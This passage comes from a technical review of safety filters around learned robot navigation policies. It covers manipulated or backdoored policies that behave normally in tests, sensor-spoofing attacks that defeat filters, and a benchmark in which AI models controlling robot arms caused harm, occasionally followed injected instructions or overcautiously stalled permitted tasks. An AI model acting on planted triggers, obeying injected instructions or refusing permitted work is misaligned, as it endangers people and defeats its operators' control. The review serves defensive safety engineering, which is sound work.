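Hajizadeh and colleagues trained a separate policy with each controller, so the first two rows do not show the effect on an unchanged policy. The last two rows isolate the barrier conditions but involve no learned policy. In both pairs, collisions fell by about ten percentage points and the controller took seven to eight times as long. In the most crowded scene, the barrier conditions lowered success from 49% to 43% when the robot headed straight for the final goal, probably because it reached places where the barrier conditions and its acceleration limits left little room to manoeuvre.

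About one in five OASIS runs still ended in a collision, counting runs that reached the edge of the test area as collisions. Barrier theory would rule this out if its assumptions held, but the controller strictly enforces only one barrier condition per obstacle, the one for the current step, and can relax the others for a penalty. The theory also assumes continuous control, whereas the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. No proof covers the recovery and braking commands it uses when the optimisation fails.

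### Why the studies don't give a ranking

These figures are less comparable than they seem. For example, SaferPath's 0.16 collisions per run for ViNT looks close to the camera-only filter's 14% collision rate in simulation, but a SaferPath run continues after a collision, so one bad run can contribute several. In the camera-only study, a run ends at the first contact, and a walking person causes most of the remaining collisions.

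The studies also use different baselines, so their percentage reductions in collisions are not directly comparable. The tests of SaferPath, CARE and the camera-only filter compare a filtered policy with the policy alone. Most of the legged-robot tests compare a planner that has a barrier with the same planner without one, and OASIS also changes the training.

Differences in speed make the results even harder to compare. CARE's robots moved at up to 0.2 m/s, a speed at which the example disc could stop within 2 cm, while the reachability study's ground robot drove at 1 m/s and could not stop. Computing times are also hard to compare. The camera-only filter's 9.2 milliseconds cover one pass through a network on a small onboard computer, while OASIS's 36 milliseconds cover prediction and optimisation on a workstation but not the policy.

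A fair ranking would require testing every safety layer with the same policy, robot and scenes. The comparison would also need to include a corridor-constrained predictive filter with a stored fallback, which none of these studies uses around a learned policy.

### Deadlock and lost time

A filter prevents collisions by changing the robot's movements, which may keep the robot from reaching its goal. In the extreme case, the robot deadlocks. For example, once a filter has stopped the robot in front of a box, the camera image barely changes, so a policy such as ViNT is likely to keep outputting the same blocked movement. NoMaD samples randomly, so it may eventually produce a different path, but this is not guaranteed.

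Most studies report timeouts instead of deadlocks. A robot can also time out because it moved too slowly, so the number of timeouts is an upper limit on the number of deadlocks.

In the simulations by Yoo and colleagues, the camera-only filter reduced the share of runs with a collision by 33 percentage points. Successful arrivals rose by 25 points and timeouts by 8. On the real robot, the filter reduced collisions by 32 in 90 runs, while successes rose by 25 and timeouts by 7. In both settings, additional successes accounted for about three-quarters of the net reduction in collisions, and additional timeouts accounted for the rest.

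An older filter tested in the same simulations, NeRF-CBF, had a much worse effect on progress. It tries random variations of the proposed command and stops the robot if none passes. In the lobby scene with the imitation-trained policy, it reduced collisions from 35% to 24% of runs, but timeouts rose from zero to 54% and success fell from 65% to 22%.

A more cautious filter tends to cause fewer collisions but more timeouts. When Yoo and colleagues removed the margin for errors in the person's velocity, collisions with the person rose from 10.8% to 15.3%, while timeouts fell from 12.1% to 9.2%. The reduction in collisions seems worth the extra timeouts here, but a warehouse operator might want to know both rates before choosing a margin.

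The policy also affects how often the robot gets stuck, because a safety layer can keep it away from walls without giving it a good route. In the simulated lobby, 89% of ViNT's runs with the camera-only filter were free of collisions, but its success rate rose only from 38% without a filter to 47%. Timeouts rose from 32% to 42% of runs. In SaferPath's narrow corridors, the robot did not arrive in time in 10 of 50 runs with ViNT and 23 of 50 with NoMaD.

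CARE's main drawback is slower travel. It lengthened the robots' paths by at most 4% but their travel times by up to 24%, probably in large part because the robots turned on the spot.

One test in the legged-robot study used a fixed obstacle, no route planner and five runs per model. Without the barrier, the robot guided by Claude reached the target object in four runs, colliding in some of them. With the barrier, it never collided but never reached the object. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited reasoning, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model had reached the object without the barrier. The barrier probably blocked the direct route, and neither the model nor the local planner found another, though five runs are too few to be sure.

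A route planner can help in such cases by leading the robot around a mapped obstacle. In a test with a planner and an obstacle that appeared suddenly, the same model completed three of five runs without a collision. The two tests differ in more than the planner, so the improvement only suggests that the planner helped.

### Training the policy with the filter

In the SaferPath, CARE and camera-only tests, the policy was trained without its safety layer. Training the two together might reduce the loss of progress. Suppose the disc can reach its goal in six seconds through a gap that is slightly too narrow for it, or in nine seconds by a detour. A policy trained without a filter and with a weak penalty for collisions may learn to take the gap. Adding the filter afterwards would then leave the disc stuck at the gap. If the filter is present throughout training, heading for the gap never leads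 to the goal, so the policy can learn to take the detour.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the best performance a policy can reach. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes a command only if it would take the robot to a state where its safety can no longer be guaranteed. The robot must also start in a safe state and use the same filter after training.

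In the proof, the filter is perfect, so everything the robot does is safe and the filtered policy cannot do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it remains available during training. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe result without it. A reinforcement learning method that would normally find the best policy can still do so, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

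Real predictive filters are more restrictive than this. If the disc fits through the gap but the filter's safety margin closes it, a policy trained with that filter learns the detour and takes three seconds longer on every trip, even though the gap was safe to drive through. Short horizons and convex corridors can also block safe commands, and the theorem does not bound the resulting loss in performance.

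Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks and five training runs per method. One of their filters, which simulates the fallback until the robot has stopped, allowed no safety violations during training, and the resulting policies scored at least as well as policies trained without a filter. The experiments don't compare this with adding the filter only after training, so they don't measure the benefit of training the policy and filter together. However, the paper cites earlier reports of policies that didn't account for their filter and kept triggering it, which made the robot oscillate.

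OASIS measures more directly how much it helps to inform the policy about the controller. At each decision, its policy receives one extra number showing whether all the controller's recent optimisations succeeded. Over three training runs, average success was 76.5% with this number and 69.9% without it, under the same reward. Penalising failed optimisations during training did not help by itself, since policies trained with neither the number nor the penalty reached 71.6%. Giving the policy this information while driving therefore appears more useful than penalising it for failed optimisations in training.

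GNM, ViNT and NoMaD learn by imitation, so the theorem about reinforcement learning does not apply to them directly. Tearle and colleagues trained a racing car by imitation with its filter switched on, and after a few rounds of training the filter made almost no major interventions. A similar approach might work for a navigation policy, but an operator with a black-box policy could not use it because it requires access to the training process.

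Training with a filter can also make the policy depend on it. In Oh and colleagues' formulation, the reward depends only on the corrected command, so an unsafe proposal gets the same reward as the safe command that replaces it. Training therefore doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, and the policy may drive well with the filter but crash as soon as the filter is switched off.

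## When an attacker influences the policy but not the sensors

An attacker who wants a robot to crash can try to manipulate its navigation policy. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and describes attacks on a robot's training, its inputs and the instructions it receives. A manipulated policy can drive normally in every test and change its behaviour only in conditions the attacker chose. Defences against manipulated training lag behind the attacks. For robot control, Li and colleagues found only one defence tested on more than Atari games. Most of the robot-control studies in the survey use simulated bodies or robot arms, so it is less clear how vulnerable navigation policies are.

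An attacker may be able to influence the policy but not the filter, which still has the robot's true state, a correct map and its proper settings. This could happen on a robot whose policy steers by camera while its filter uses a laser scanner. An altered image may cause the policy to steer the robot towards a wall, but the filter's map still shows the wall.

### A hostile proposal is one more proposal

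The safety proof already covers this case because its induction holds for any sequence of proposed commands, including one chosen to cause a crash. Suppose the disc approaches a wall at 1 m/s with 0.55 m of clearance, and the policy proposes to keep going. The filter brakes at 0.49 m/s² whether the policy was poorly trained and the wall looks like open floor in the camera image, or an attacker trained the policy to hit walls.

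The filter therefore doesn't have to detect the manipulation. This is an advantage over testing, because an attacker can pick conditions that no tester is likely to try.

The argument requires that the policy influence the filter only through its proposals, but some designs give it more influence. Borquez and Fisac's filter widens its margin when the policy's confidence is low, so a manipulated policy that reports high confidence could keep the margin narrow. A corridor grown around the policy's path is less of a problem, as long as the filter checks the finished corridor against the map.

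Relying on forecasts of the policy's behaviour is also risky. Kim and colleagues see it as a weakness that backup-based filters judge a policy only through the backup manoeuvre. With a hostile policy this is also a strength, because the check does not depend on what the policy does next. Gatekeeper, by contrast, relies on a simulation of the policy's own driving. If the real policy departs from the simulation, the stored time for switching to the backup may come too late. To stay safe, the robot would have to carry out the simulated commands until the switch, instead of whatever the policy proposes.

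### Flights with a hostile operator

The most direct tests of hostile proposals used a person in place of a manipulated policy. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) flew a 2.6 kg drone through a forest while an operator deliberately steered it at tree trunks and foliage. The filter slowed and deflected the drone, which did not hit anything. The paper reports this as one experiment and does not state how many times the operator tried to cause a crash.

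This was a neural control barrier function (CBF) filter, a type that does not plan a stopping manoeuvre. A trained network computed the barrier from the drone's velocity and 32 laser distances, and the filter corrected the commanded acceleration 20 times a second.

The same paper reports simulations with many more trials. The simulated drone started at one end of a walled area, 20 by 10 m, with three, five or ten pillars. It received a constant command to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards the pillars and the far wall, which would have caused a collision in every run without the filter. With the filter, 0.3% to 5.0% of runs had collisions, depending on the setting, with apparently 1,000 runs per setting. With three pillars, adding a 0.1-second delay raised the collision rate from 2.2% to 5.0%. Collisions were rarer with ten pillars than with three, perhaps because the drone had less room to pick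 up speed.

A constant command is a crude attack because it does not adapt to the filter's weak spots. Harms and colleagues found some of these weak spots by testing the network on random states unseen in training. The condition that limits how fast the barrier may fall did not hold in 1.1% of these states. The network also marked 0.08% of states inside obstacles as safe. An attacker who knew where such states were could probably cause more collisions than the constant command did.

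Two later papers repeated the operator test with barriers computed from a formula instead of a network. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), an operator again tried to crash a drone in a forest, this time in a slight wind. The drone kept the required distance from every mapped obstacle, but the barrier value often fell below zero, which means the drone left the set that the filter treats as safe.

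*Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar flight in a university hallway. The filter steered the drone over and around obstacles and stopped it in front of a wall. The barrier value dropped below zero only briefly, which the paper attributes to obstacles that suddenly came into view, sensor noise and imperfect tracking of the commands. This drone used a depth camera with a limited field of view and kept no map, so a sideways command could have sent it towards something it had not seen. To reduce this risk, the filter also used a soft constraint to discourage horizontal motion out of the camera's view. A predictive filter that counts unseen space as occupied would rule out such motion.

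Three flights without a collision are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If each flight counts as one trial, the true collision rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that, since each flight presumably included several attempts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting all exposure, near misses and interventions, because an absence of collisions is evidence only about the system version, scenarios and amount of exposure tested.

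### One-step filters and proven terminal sets

In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that all seven one-step safety filters they tested on a humanoid robot could fail under legitimate task requests. They argue that such filters optimise only the current step and that a real fix requires predictive control with feasibility guarantees.

A one-step filter can be left with no permitted command, as happened when the disc drove into the funnel between two walls, unless the designer has proved that one will always exist. An ordinary policy may seldom drive into a funnel at full speed, but a hostile policy can do so whenever it finds a funnel.

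A predictive filter with a proven terminal safe set rejects every command that would take the robot into a state from which no plan ends at rest in free space.

A filter's safety depends more on its proof than on how many steps it plans ahead. Suppose the disc's filter plans five steps ahead but has no terminal condition. At 1 m/s, five cycles of full braking take the disc only 0.375 m, so with 0.45 m of clearance the filter still finds a collision-free plan. But the disc needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall just after the plan ends. Conversely, a one-step filter whose barrier accounted for braking was as safe as a predictive one in front of a single wall.

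The terminal set also has to suit the robot. A disc-shaped robot on wheels can stand still, but a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall over, so its designer has to find states from which it can stay both upright and clear of obstacles.

*Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) shows how much it can help to consider what happens after the plan ends. The researchers gave a one-fifth-scale car an objective that rewarded crashing, to imitate a perception system that had given the controller the wrong goal. They compared three versions of an MPC controller that samples many possible motions and combines the best ones. The basic version quickly drove into the nearest track boundary. The second added a penalty based on a hand-designed barrier and crashed at the first turn. The third used a learned barrier to account for safety beyond the planning horizon and completed ten laps without a collision.

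The car visibly oscillated during those laps because the objective kept pulling it towards the edge. In another test, the researchers set a dangerously high target speed, and again only the third version avoided a crash. But the learned barrier is an approximation and carries no guarantee. In simulation at a target speed of 12 m/s, the same controller collided in 6% of runs even without a hostile objective. Unlike a safety filter, this controller contained both the hostile objective and the safety constraint.

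Tearle and colleagues ran the closest test to this case for a predictive filter with a terminal safe set. Their filter kept a miniature racing car on the track despite deliberately bad driving, though the paper shows only one lap of this. The filter constrained only the two front corners of a box around the car, so it did not directly guard against a slide that swung the rear outwards.

Other tests of predictive filters involved carelessness or bad luck rather than an attack. In Bena and colleagues' test, the person steering the humanoid ignored safety but was not trying to cause a collision. *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics* (2024) started a simulated drone at 2.25 m/s straight towards a cylinder, well outside its policy's training data. The policy, which nobody had manipulated, did not avoid the cylinder alone but did with a predictive filter.

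Literature searches in December 2026 found no direct test of a corridor-based MPC filter around a manipulated navigation policy. The case for such a filter therefore rests on the proof and these related experiments. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in simulation by replacing the policy with an optimiser that searches for the proposals most likely to cause a collision.

### Why hostility still matters

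If every assumption in the proof held exactly, a hostile policy would not change the collision rate. But real filters occasionally make errors, even with a correct state and map. For example, a wheel may slip further than the margin allows, or a solver may return a plan that slightly violates a constraint. These errors matter most when the robot is at the edge of what the filter permits, and a hostile policy can keep it there.

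As an invented example, suppose a filter runs at 10 steps per second, or 36,000 steps an hour, and errs once in 10,000 steps at the safety boundary and never elsewhere. If an ordinary policy spends 1% of its time at the boundary, it takes 360 steps there each hour, and the filter averages 0.036 errors an hour, or about one every 28 hours. If a hostile policy stays at the boundary all the time, the filter averages 3.6 errors an hour, or about one every 17 minutes.

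The filter is equally reliable per boundary step in both cases, but a test with the ordinary policy would understate how many errors a hostile policy could cause. If errors are independent, a ten-hour test with the ordinary policy has a 70% chance of showing none, while the hostile policy would cause about 36 in the same time. Not every error leads to a collision, since the robot may have some margin left or may recover in the next cycle. However, a hostile policy may steer the robot to places where the filter errs more often than once in 10,000 steps, and the factor of 100 would then be too low.

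A designer can reduce this exposure by having the filter count its interventions and, when there are too many, slow the robot down or stop it until someone has checked the policy. A lower speed shortens the braking distance and usually makes errors in the motion model matter less. But counting interventions does not catch a policy that stays just inside the boundary, so the filter would also have to record how much clearance remains. Even with both measures, the filter still needs to be tested with deliberately bad proposals, because that is the only way to estimate its error rate under the conditions an attacker would create.

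An attacker can also use the policy to wear out parts that the safety proof depends on. A policy that commands full acceleration whenever the filter allows it makes the robot brake hard far more often than in normal use. If this weakens the brakes, the stored plans no longer leave enough distance to stop.

### Harms that collision avoidance leaves open

A filter that prevents every collision can still let an attacker do a lot of damage. For example, if an attacker changes the goal, a hospital robot may carry medicine safely to the wrong ward. The filter can keep the robot out of forbidden rooms, regardless of the policy, by treating them as obstacles, but it cannot detect when the robot is heading to the wrong permitted room.

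The robot can also get in people's way. Its disc is 0.6 m wide, so in the middle of a 1 m doorway it leaves only 0.2 m on each side. The filter will let the robot stand there indefinitely. Unlike an ordinary deadlock, this blockage can occur without the filter intervening. It could be a nuisance in an office and dangerous at a fire exit.

A policy can disrupt the robot's work without stopping it permanently. Suppose the disc repeatedly accelerates to 1 m/s and then brakes to a halt. In open space the filter passes all these commands, but the average speed is 0.5 m/s, so each trip takes about twice as long. Repeated stops may also spill a load or confuse people walking nearby.

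Preventing these harms requires other checks. A supervisor program could compare the robot's destination with the original order, set a time limit for each trip and move the robot out of doorways. The supervisor should send its movement commands through the safety filter too, so that a mistake in the supervisor does not cause a collision.

Harms that depend on what the robot is handling are harder to specify. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, contains 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one, the robot has to move a cup to a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. In another, the robot has to put a dumbbell in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell.

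Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose AI models as controllers of robot arms. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% in simulation to 76.92% on the physical robot. The researchers then added LEASH, a safety layer in which a separate model reviews the task, each proposed action and certain irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper. Each simulation figure below is based on 276 runs.

| Model | Simulation: harm rate | Simulation with LEASH | Physical robot: harmful runs | Physical robot with LEASH |
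|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

These rates do not show how often a collision filter would fail to prevent harm. The benchmark counts potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and some of the harm involved collisions. In physical trials, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both moved the arm so erratically that it struck the table, which a motion filter might have prevented. The results also come from arms on tables, and a mobile robot could do harm in different ways. For instance, a delivery cart could leave a flammable load beside a heater without touching anything.

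Most of the harm did not require an attacker. Some tasks included injected instructions, but models other than GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 followed one only once. In 29 of the simulated tasks, the user's own instruction was harmful. These tasks are the closest match to a navigation policy with a manipulated goal. The models did moderately well on them and worse on tasks where the goal was harmless but the route or method was dangerous, so checking only the goal would miss many problems.

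Like a safety filter, LEASH treats the main controller as a black box. It added only 1.66% to the average time per run for the two models compared. On the physical robot, four of the five models safely completed 11 of 13 tasks with it. They were too cautious to complete the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing over a small knife. A collision filter with a wide margin can similarly stop a robot at a narrow door.

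A mobile robot could use both kinds of layer, one to check the purpose of a trip and the other to check its motion. But the reviewer in LEASH is a learned model that checks camera images against written rules, so it has no worst-case guarantee. Even zero harmful runs out of 13 is compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

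## When an attacker also corrupts what the filter sees

A safety filter can work even when the policy is unreliable, but it needs a roughly correct estimate of the robot's surroundings. Many robots get that estimate from the same camera that the policy uses to steer. One false image can then cause the policy to issue a dangerous command and also prevent the filter from detecting the danger.

### One false reading, two failures

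Suppose the disc drives at 1 m/s towards a wide wall, and its reported clearance is 0.2 m too large. The filter lets the disc keep its speed for another cycle only if the reported clearance is at least 0.6 m. When the reported clearance is exactly 0.6 m, the filter passes the command, although the true clearance is 0.4 m. One cycle later, the true clearance is 0.3 m and the filter brakes fully. The filter's plan has the disc stopping just at the wall, but the disc hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s.

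The filter's calculations were correct, but its proof holds only if the state and map are correct. The filter's log would show an ordinary stop in front of a wall, so counting interventions would not reveal the problem.

SaferPath and CARE both build their maps from the policy's own camera image, using a learned depth model. If that model places a box too far away, nothing later in the system can correct the error. The camera-only filter that Yoo and colleagues trained also depends on the policy's images. When obstacles come from a stored map, an error of 0.2 m in a shared position estimate shifts every wall by 0.2 m relative to the robot. A filter that builds its corridor from the latest laser scan largely avoids this, since the scanner measures distances from the robot itself.

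Sharing sensors between the policy and the filter can remove most of the filter's benefit. Suppose the policy heads for an obstacle in one run in 100, and the filter overlooks an obstacle in one run in 100. Independent failures would coincide in one run in 10,000, but if the same bad images cause both, they can coincide in one run in 100, and the filter then prevents no collisions. Running the filter on a separate computer does not help if both computers receive the same image.

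Designers can measure ordinary sensor errors and allow for them with a safety margin, but an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of an error. A defence therefore has to assume some limit on the attacker. GUARDIAN assumes a limit on how much each input can change, and the secure safety filter assumes one on how many sensor readings are false.

### GUARDIAN: filtering for the worst possible state

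In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) present a safety filter for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their state from sensor data. They assume that an attacker can change each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by at most a known amount ε. The filter takes four steps in each cycle.

1. It considers every image within ε of the one it received. The unaltered image is one of these.
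2. A verification tool computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output for all of these images. The bounds are mathematically guaranteed, which testing a sample of images could not achieve.
3. The filter widens the bounds by the network's maximum error on unaltered images. This gives a box of states that contains the true one.
4. The filter passes the proposed command if it would be safe from every state in the box. Otherwise it applies the command with the best worst case.

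A command is safe here if it leads to a state from which the vehicle can stay within its limits indefinitely, despite bounded disturbances. Rober and colleagues compute these states in advance on a grid, which limits the method to systems with few state variables.

Suppose the network estimates that the disc has 0.8 m of clearance. An attacker could have shifted the estimate by up to 0.15 m, and the network may be wrong by another 0.05 m. The true clearance is therefore between 0.6 and 1 m, and the filter has to use 0.6 m. This would have prevented the collision with the wall. But if the estimates are correct and the uncertainty stays the same, the disc stops 0.2 m short of the wall. Applying the same allowance on both sides would keep the disc from passing through any doorway narrower than 1 m.

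The safety proof also assumes that the vehicle has a single control input and that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control is safe for every state in the box. The box must be small enough for the second assumption to hold, and this can only be checked while the vehicle is running.

A taxiing aircraft fits these assumptions well because it only has to steer. In simulation, it travelled at 5 m/s on a runway that extended 10 m either side of the centre line, and a network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Under attack, the unfiltered aircraft left the runway, but the aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on it. On one short stretch, the box of possible states extended beyond the edge of the runway, but steering hard to the right still kept the aircraft safe because it moved every state in the box in the safe direction. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000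 trajectories consistent with the images, and all stayed on the runway.

Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the aircraft's 0.1-second cycle. But a navigation policy's camera images are much larger, and verification becomes slower and usually less precise as networks grow.

In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. It could accelerate along two axes, and Rober and colleagues split the control problem into two, with one input each. Unlike a standard filter, GUARDIAN kept all the plotted runs inside a 10 m square. It was most cautious where the landmarks' arrangement made the position estimate easiest to distort.

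### Left or right around an obstacle

GUARDIAN works much less well when a robot has to go around an obstacle. If the obstacle may be slightly to the left or right of the robot's path, some states in the box require steering right and others require steering left, so no single direction is safe for all of them.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), tested this on a simulated robot much like the disc, one that could accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The robot had to pass a round obstacle while its position estimate was off by up to 0.5 m along each axis, depending on the setting. With GUARDIAN, it collided in some runs and often failed to arrive within 20 seconds.

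The follow-up proposes two control barrier function (CBF) filters that are less indecisive. One part of the CBF condition describes how the barrier would change without control, and the other describes the effect of the command. The first filter takes the worst value of the uncontrolled part over the whole box, but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimated state. After choosing a command, it can check whether that shortcut could matter, and if not, the command is provably safe. The second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that learns how much margin to add, and has no formal guarantee.

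Neither filter allowed a collision in 1,000 simulated runs per setting. The learned version's extra caution slowed a simulated quadrotor only slightly. With position errors of up to 0.3 m, the quadrotor reached the goal in 4.56 seconds on average, compared with 4.50 seconds under a standard CBF filter, with which it collided in 17.7% of runs.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 walking between two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot stayed safe in seven of ten runs with a standard filter and in all ten with the learned filter. The sample is small, and the errors were steady and stayed within the filter's assumed bound. An attacker could vary the error to suit the robot's position, which the researchers did not test.

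A corridor filter could use the same box of states by tightening the corridor until its plan avoids obstacles from every state in the box. Because the corridor fixes which side of an obstacle the robot passes on, the filter would not switch between left and right. If the uncertainty made the gap on that side too narrow, the robot would brake in front of the obstacle and deadlock. None of these experiments tested such a filter.

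### The secure safety filter: checking sensors against each other

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of sensors but can change their readings by any amount. The filter does not require knowledge of which sensors these are.

Suppose the disc has three range sensors facing the wall, at most one of which is corrupted, and they report clearances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 m. The filter leaves out each sensor in turn and checks whether the other two agree. They agree only when it leaves out the 0.6 m reading, so the true clearance is 0.4 m. With two sensors reporting 0.4 and 0.6 m, either could be the false one, so the filter has to choose a command that is safe for both clearances. With only one sensor, the true clearance could be anything.

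The full method does this with a short history of readings and commands. For each combination of sensors that might be intact, it looks for a state that fits both the readings and a linear motion model, allowing for a known amount of noise. If no state fits, it discards the combination. It then predicts the remaining states forward to the present and adds a margin for noise. Finally, it picks the command that satisfies the CBF condition for all of these states and is closest to the proposed command.

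Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, give the general rule for how far noise-free sensors narrow down the state when an attacker controls up to s of them. If the remaining sensors can still determine the state after any 2s are removed, only the true state is possible. If they can always do so after removing s sensors, but not always after removing 2s, a finite list of possible states remains. If removing s sensors can leave the state undetermined, the list can be infinite. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, reaches a similar conclusion for phone networks, where a monitor's guarantee fails if too many of its inputs can be false, and enough trusted inputs restore it.

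Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Eight readings with one false give eight combinations, but eleven readings with five false give 462. A faster method in the second paper avoids checking them all by combining the worst parts of different possible states, even when those parts could not occur together. This makes it more cautious, and in simulation it changed the commands more than the exact method did.

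The first paper tested the secure safety filter on a drone that flew around a square route just inside a fixed boundary. The filter received two copies of each position and velocity, and the researchers falsified one position reading in four ways. An ordinary CBF filter let the drone cross the boundary in two of the four cases in simulation and in three on a real drone. In each of those cases, the drone returned to the permitted area and resumed its route after the researchers switched on the secure filter. In one real flight, it then stayed further from one side of the boundary than necessary.

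The real drone carried two sets of sensors, but in these flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first. The experiment therefore tested how the filter handles conflicting data, not how well two physical sensors agree. Two satellite receivers, for example, could both be wrong for the same reason.

The formal guarantee also assumes that a suitable command always exists. When none existed, the drone received a zero-velocity command. That is sensible inside a fixed boundary, but a robot at full speed still needs room to stop.

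This approach could work well for a mobile robot's position, which wheel sensors, a laser scanner and a camera can all help to estimate. Obstacles are harder because the robot has to sense them, whereas the boundary in the drone tests was known in advance. If the robot has two obstacle sensors and one may be corrupted, it can be set to treat floor as free only when both sensors show it as free. A single false reading then can't hide a box, but it can still stop the robot by showing a box that isn't there.

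### Noisy and delayed distances

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested several filters without defences of this kind on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid reaching for goals among obstacles. One test added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, to the distances the filter received. The other delayed those distances by up to ten simulation steps. The simulated robot and obstacles were otherwise unchanged.

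A potential-field filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, deteriorated sharply under low and medium noise, while a CBF filter stayed fairly stable. Under delay, however, the potential-field filter had the fewest collision steps, and the safe set algorithm filter had the most at the longest delay. A designer who tested only with noise would therefore have rejected the filter that performed best under delay.

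Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used one benchmark task to keep the conditions the same, and they ran few repetitions because a full benchmark run often took several hours. Random noise is also a mild test of security because errors in different directions partly cancel out over several cycles, unlike the constant 0.2 m error that made the disc hit the wall.

For mobile robots, the study mainly shows that results with accurate distances do not reliably predict results with inaccurate ones. It does not show how much noise or delay a wheeled robot can tolerate. At full speed, the disc would travel a metre in ten of its control cycles, but a simulation step is probably much shorter than a control cycle. None of the filters was a predictive filter with a stored stopping plan.

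### Learned policies with degraded satellite positioning

Once a system has worked out the worst state that fits its readings, it can give that state to the filter or to the policy. Zongo and Wei (2026) compared the two in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing routes. Once a second, a policy trained with accurate positions made each drone slow down, speed up or hold its speed. At the worst setting, an adversary could shift each reported position by up to 60 m along each axis and each reported speed by up to 2 m/s to make the drones seem safer than they were.

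The system assumed that each pair of drones was closer together and approaching each other faster than reported. In the first version, a one-step CBF filter used this worst case to check the policy's commands. In the second, the policy received the worst case as its input, and the system executed its commands unchanged.

The CBF filter gave no measurable improvement. Giving the policy the worst case cut near-collisions (approaches within 100 m) from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all levels of degradation. At the most severe level, they fell from 0.67 to 0.08. With accurate signals, however, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08, or from about two to about eight over the 100 episodes run in each setting, apparently because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist.

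Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the policy's training. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and the filter interrupted those manoeuvres because it considered only the next second. The filter was also weak. It could choose from only three speed changes, its barrier was a hand-designed formula, and it had no braking manoeuvre to fall back on because the drones could not stop. The study therefore shows that a cautious state estimate does not make up for a weak filter, but it provides little evidence about a predictive filter on a robot that can brake to a halt.

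Applying the successful version to ViNT would be difficult because ViNT's input is a series of images. Redrawing a camera image so that every obstacle looks closer is harder than changing a reported position by 40 m. The method also relies on the policy to respond sensibly, so it gives no protection against a manipulated policy. A robot whose policy takes distances as input could give the worst case to both the policy and a predictive filter, but Zongo and Wei did not test this combination.

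### Separate sensors and stopping circuits

A simpler defence is to give the robot a second way to detect obstacles that shares as little as possible with the policy. Suppose the disc also has a laser scanner wired directly to its brakes, which triggers full braking whenever something is within 0.6 m ahead. Even with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the disc stops before the wall, whatever the camera shows. The circuit needs no map, position estimate or learned depth model.

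A fixed zone of 0.6 m would also stop the disc from approaching a shelf or charging station. The circuit can shorten the zone at low speed, for example to 7.5 cm at 0.3 m/s, but then the zone length depends on the speed measurement. If the disc is driving at 1 m/s while the circuit receives a reading of 0.3 m/s, the zone is far too short. The speed sensor therefore needs as much protection as the scanner.

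Industrial safety standards already treat these functions separately. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots in its scope. It has separate clauses on emergency stops, detecting people in the vehicle's path, detecting excessive speed, and the safety-related parts of the control system. In a guide to the standard's previous edition, TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that safe vehicle control relies on the brakes and especially on the system that detects people. Each safety function has a required performance level, a grade of reliability based on the hazards involved.

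The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor gives orders, so a command to start moving must not bypass the robot's own protection. For remote-controlled machines, the Regulation requires an automatic stop if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part or receives no validation signal within a set time. An automatic stop would also suit a safety filter whose scanner stops sending data.

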